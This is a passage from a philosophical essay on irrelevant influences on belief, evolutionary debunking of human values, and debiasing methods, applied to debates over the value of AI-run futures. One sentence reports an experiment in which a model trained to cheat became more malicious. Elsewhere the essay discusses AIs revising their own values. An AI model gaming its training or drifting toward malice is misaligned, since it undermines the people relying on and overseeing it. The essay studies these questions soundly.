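It is less obvious whether the researcher should discount her own conclusion in the same way. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant influences, meaning causes of a belief that have no bearing on whether it is true. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) takes its main example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation mostly accepted a certain distinction between two kinds of truth, while Harvard students mostly rejected it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed him, because his having studied at Oxford was no evidence for the distinction.

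Some causes of belief are harmless. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies his belief. A cause that doesn't justify a belief may be harmless too. White would never have learned that Hume was born in 1711 if he hadn't studied philosophy, but that doesn't cast doubt on the date.

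Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, proposes that discovering an irrelevant cause of your belief should lower your confidence only if that cause put you at risk of breaking your own standards of reasoning. He describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can ruin people's judgment while they feel perfectly well. She should become much less confident in her calculation, even if it is flawless. But suppose a coin toss sends a student to Oxford rather than Harvard, the two teach different basic standards, and every student applies the local ones perfectly. Elga thinks the Oxford student may keep his view and consider himself lucky. Any coherent outlook might be mistaken, and in Elga's view learning about the coin toss only reminds the student of that general worry.

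In *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, Schechter replies that this is too relaxed. In his example, God gave you your standards of reasoning, either because he wanted you to have correct ones or by tossing coins. The coin toss is more unsettling because it leaves you with no explanation of why your standards would be reliable. Schechter thinks lacking such an explanation is often a reason to be less confident, even if you have never broken those standards.

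If the researcher checked the case for AI civilizations three times and the case against them once, her situation is like the pilot's, and Elga and Schechter would both say she should be less confident. If having children instead changed her basic view of what makes a life good, Elga would let her keep her conclusion, but Schechter would ask for a reason to think that having children made her a better judge of what should be done with galaxies.

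A rule that tells people to doubt beliefs with irrelevant causes can easily go too far, because almost every belief has some. White suspects that the worry depends on requiring people to have independent grounds for trusting their own reasoning. Nobody has such grounds for all her reasoning at once, so the requirement would undermine nearly everything. Vavova answers by separating two principles:

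- Lower your confidence if you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken.
- Lower your confidence unless you have good independent reason to think you are not mistaken.

Only the second principle leads to general scepticism. You can't prove that you aren't a brain in a vat, but you also have no particular reason to think you are one. Vavova accepts the first principle and rejects the second.

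Her example is an experiment in which you read some data and become convinced that pets help chronically ill old people. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden cues to make half the participants misread the data. You can't reason that, because pets do help, you must be in the half that read the data correctly, since that argument relies on the belief in question. Similarly, the researcher can't dismiss a charge of bias by saying that an AI galaxy really would be worthless.

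Schoenfield (2014) argues in *Permission to Believe* that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational response, and that this removes some worries about irrelevant causes of belief. Perhaps the researcher and Barnett are both rational. But as Vavova points out, someone can break her own standards even when several answers are permissible, and motivated reasoning usually involves doing that.

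Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* applies the debate to motivated reasoning. One of his examples is a billionaire who sincerely concludes that taxation is theft. Worsnip argues that a belief's convenience is some evidence of motivated reasoning, which is in turn some evidence that the belief is irrational, and that this is a reason to hold it less confidently. White had argued that a disagreement is no more worrying when opinions line up with people's backgrounds or interests than when they are scattered at random. Worsnip replies that scattered opinions suggest at most that one side has reasoned badly, while opinions that match interests suggest that both sides have.

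Some philosophers think only the quality of the arguments should count, so if the researcher's arguments are in fact good, she should stay confident however convenient her conclusion is. This may describe an ideal reasoner, but it's of little use to someone trying to decide whether her arguments are as good as they seem to her.

A rough calculation shows how much confidence she might lose. Suppose she gave the claim a probability of 0.5 before thinking about it, and her unbiased reasoning gets such questions right 80% of the time. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance she was biased and would have accepted the claim whether or not it was true. She would then accept the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) and 0.6 if it were false (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1). Having accepted it, she should therefore give it a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60, down from the 0.80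 that unbiased reasoning would have justified.

This calculation treats her mind like an unreliable thermometer, which is controversial. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* explains the difficulty with another version of the hypoxia case. Before take-off, the pilot would say that certain gauge readings make it likely she has enough fuel, whatever state her brain is in later. If she follows Bayes' rule alone, she should therefore stay confident when she sees those readings, even after ground control tells her she has hypoxia. The paper argues that treating her judgment as an instrument doesn't fully solve this if she is unsure which conclusion her evidence makes rational. The 0.60 figure is still a sensible guide to how much she should discount her conclusion, but philosophers haven't agreed on a theory that justifies it.

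### Evolution as an irrelevant cause

We can discover one person's bias by comparing her with other people, but all humans share an evolutionary history. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat that history as an irrelevant cause of everyone's values. Dale and Saad illustrate the reasoning with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, and for one species of baobab it is, but you no longer have any justification for it. Debunkers think natural selection worked like the pill, favouring values that helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not those values were correct.

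Such bias casts doubt on human values as a target for AI. We would expect natural selection to make a mother feel that her own children matter most, whatever the moral truth. Dale and Saad also discuss the possibility that the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors biased humans against digital minds. If so, we might have no good reason to ignore what digital minds want when we decide which values to give AI. But Dale and Saad say that debunking pro-human beliefs may simply leave a gap in our views about how humans and AIs compare.

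The argument can also undermine the critics who use it. Evolution shaped the minds that came up with impartial value, and few beliefs are more useful to an animal than the belief that pain is bad. If the argument debunks all values, it debunks the standard by which critics fault human values. Dale and Saad point out that we can't avoid this problem by telling AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, because the claim that AI should do so is also a value judgment. An AI's own values would be no safer from the argument, since they would come from human writing and companies' training methods. Dale and Saad expect that some AIs might question their values for this reason.

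Critics therefore need an argument that debunks partiality but not impartiality. Dale and Saad say that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have offered one, arguing that evolution undercuts egoistic values but not impartial values of universal benevolence. This is initially somewhat plausible, because natural selection is unlikely to have favoured caring as much about strangers on another continent as about one's own children. People who accept universal benevolence must then have got it from somewhere else, perhaps from reasoning.

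One objection is that impartiality only settles how much weight each being gets. We also need to know what is good for those beings, and our beliefs about pleasure and pain have an obvious evolutionary explanation. A defender could answer that someone in agony learns from the experience itself that agony is bad, without relying on an evolved belief. Another objection is that a belief that doesn't help us reproduce can still have arisen for reasons unrelated to its truth. Perhaps compassion evolved for children and neighbours, and people extended it to strangers because they had begun to trade with them. The defender could reply that people extended it because they noticed that their reasons for helping a neighbour applied equally to a stranger, which is how we would expect people to discover a moral truth. Both histories are plausible and may be partly right.

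Defenders of human values can instead argue that moral truth depends on our attitudes. Showing that a rule of etiquette is only a custom doesn't debunk it, because custom is what makes it correct. The philosopher Sharon Street draws a similar conclusion about morality. Like Yudkowsky's definition of "right", this view protects human values by tying goodness to them. Dale and Saad doubt that it protects them completely. Evolution may also have influenced our views about the nature of morality, and people who reflect with full knowledge of their evolutionary history might reject some of their present values.

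Vavova's principle suggests a limit on evolutionary debunking. If we set aside every value we hold, we have no independent ground for judging them mistaken, so the principle doesn't tell us to give them all up. Dale and Saad likewise think that the arguments against all values are arguably the least plausible. A narrower argument could still discredit favouritism towards our own species, in which case human values as they stand would not be the best target for AI. That wouldn't show that unaligned AI would do better, because we would have to judge both futures by whichever values remained.

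Dale and Saad think an AI should err towards changing its values too little in response to such arguments, since a bad change could be catastrophic and people can make a good one later. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. They admit this is less attractive where doing nothing is dangerous, as in motorway driving.

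### Remedies

Learning what caused a belief can be worrying without being a good enough reason to give it up. Yarandi (2023) argues that in such cases the worry gives us a practical reason to try to settle it. In experiments, teaching people about bias and making them justify themselves had mostly disappointing results, but some more specific procedures have worked better.

One remedy is to consider the opposite. In a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. The researchers told some of them to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and this corrected their tendency to favour studies they agreed with. Telling people to be as fair as a judge or juror did not correct it. The bargainers who listed weaknesses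 in their own case did something similar to considering the opposite.

One experiment found that a model trained to cheat became more malicious. The researcher could ask how good she would have thought the experiment was if the model had become kinder. Before estimating the value of an AI-run future, she could also write down the best reasons for thinking it would be as good as a human-run one, and Barnett could write down the best reasons for thinking it would be almost worthless.

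Blinding hides information that people could use to work out which answer they want to give. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) looked at medical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others didn't. On average, those who knew exaggerated the treatment's benefit by 36%, measured as an odds ratio. In blind analysis, physicists may have a computer add a secret number to their results and remove it only after they have settled on their methods.

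For AI futures, one team could describe fifty possible civilizations in detail without saying who founded them. A second group would give each a value, *v*. A third group, who never saw those values, would estimate the probability, *p*, that humans with aligned AI would create each civilization, and then do the same for unaligned AI. Someone else would work out the value of each future:

V = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + p₅₀v₅₀

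Nobody could adjust an estimate after seeing a total they disliked. However, the third group would know which future it was considering and might assign the pleasant civilizations to humans, so it should include people from both sides.

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and agree beforehand on what each result would show. This doesn't always bring their views closer. In a project that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger spent eight weeks discussing their disagreement. At the end, the first group still typically put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the second group at about 0.1%. The project was more useful for identifying which developments would change people's minds.

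Barnett and his critic could try the same with the value of AI futures. They might put models that had no safety training in charge of resources in a simulated economy, and measure how much the models spent on the welfare of others. Before seeing the results, each would write down how much a high or low figure would change his estimate of what unaligned AI would do with a galaxy. If one of them couldn't name a result that would change his estimate, listeners would have a reason to give his testimony less weight.
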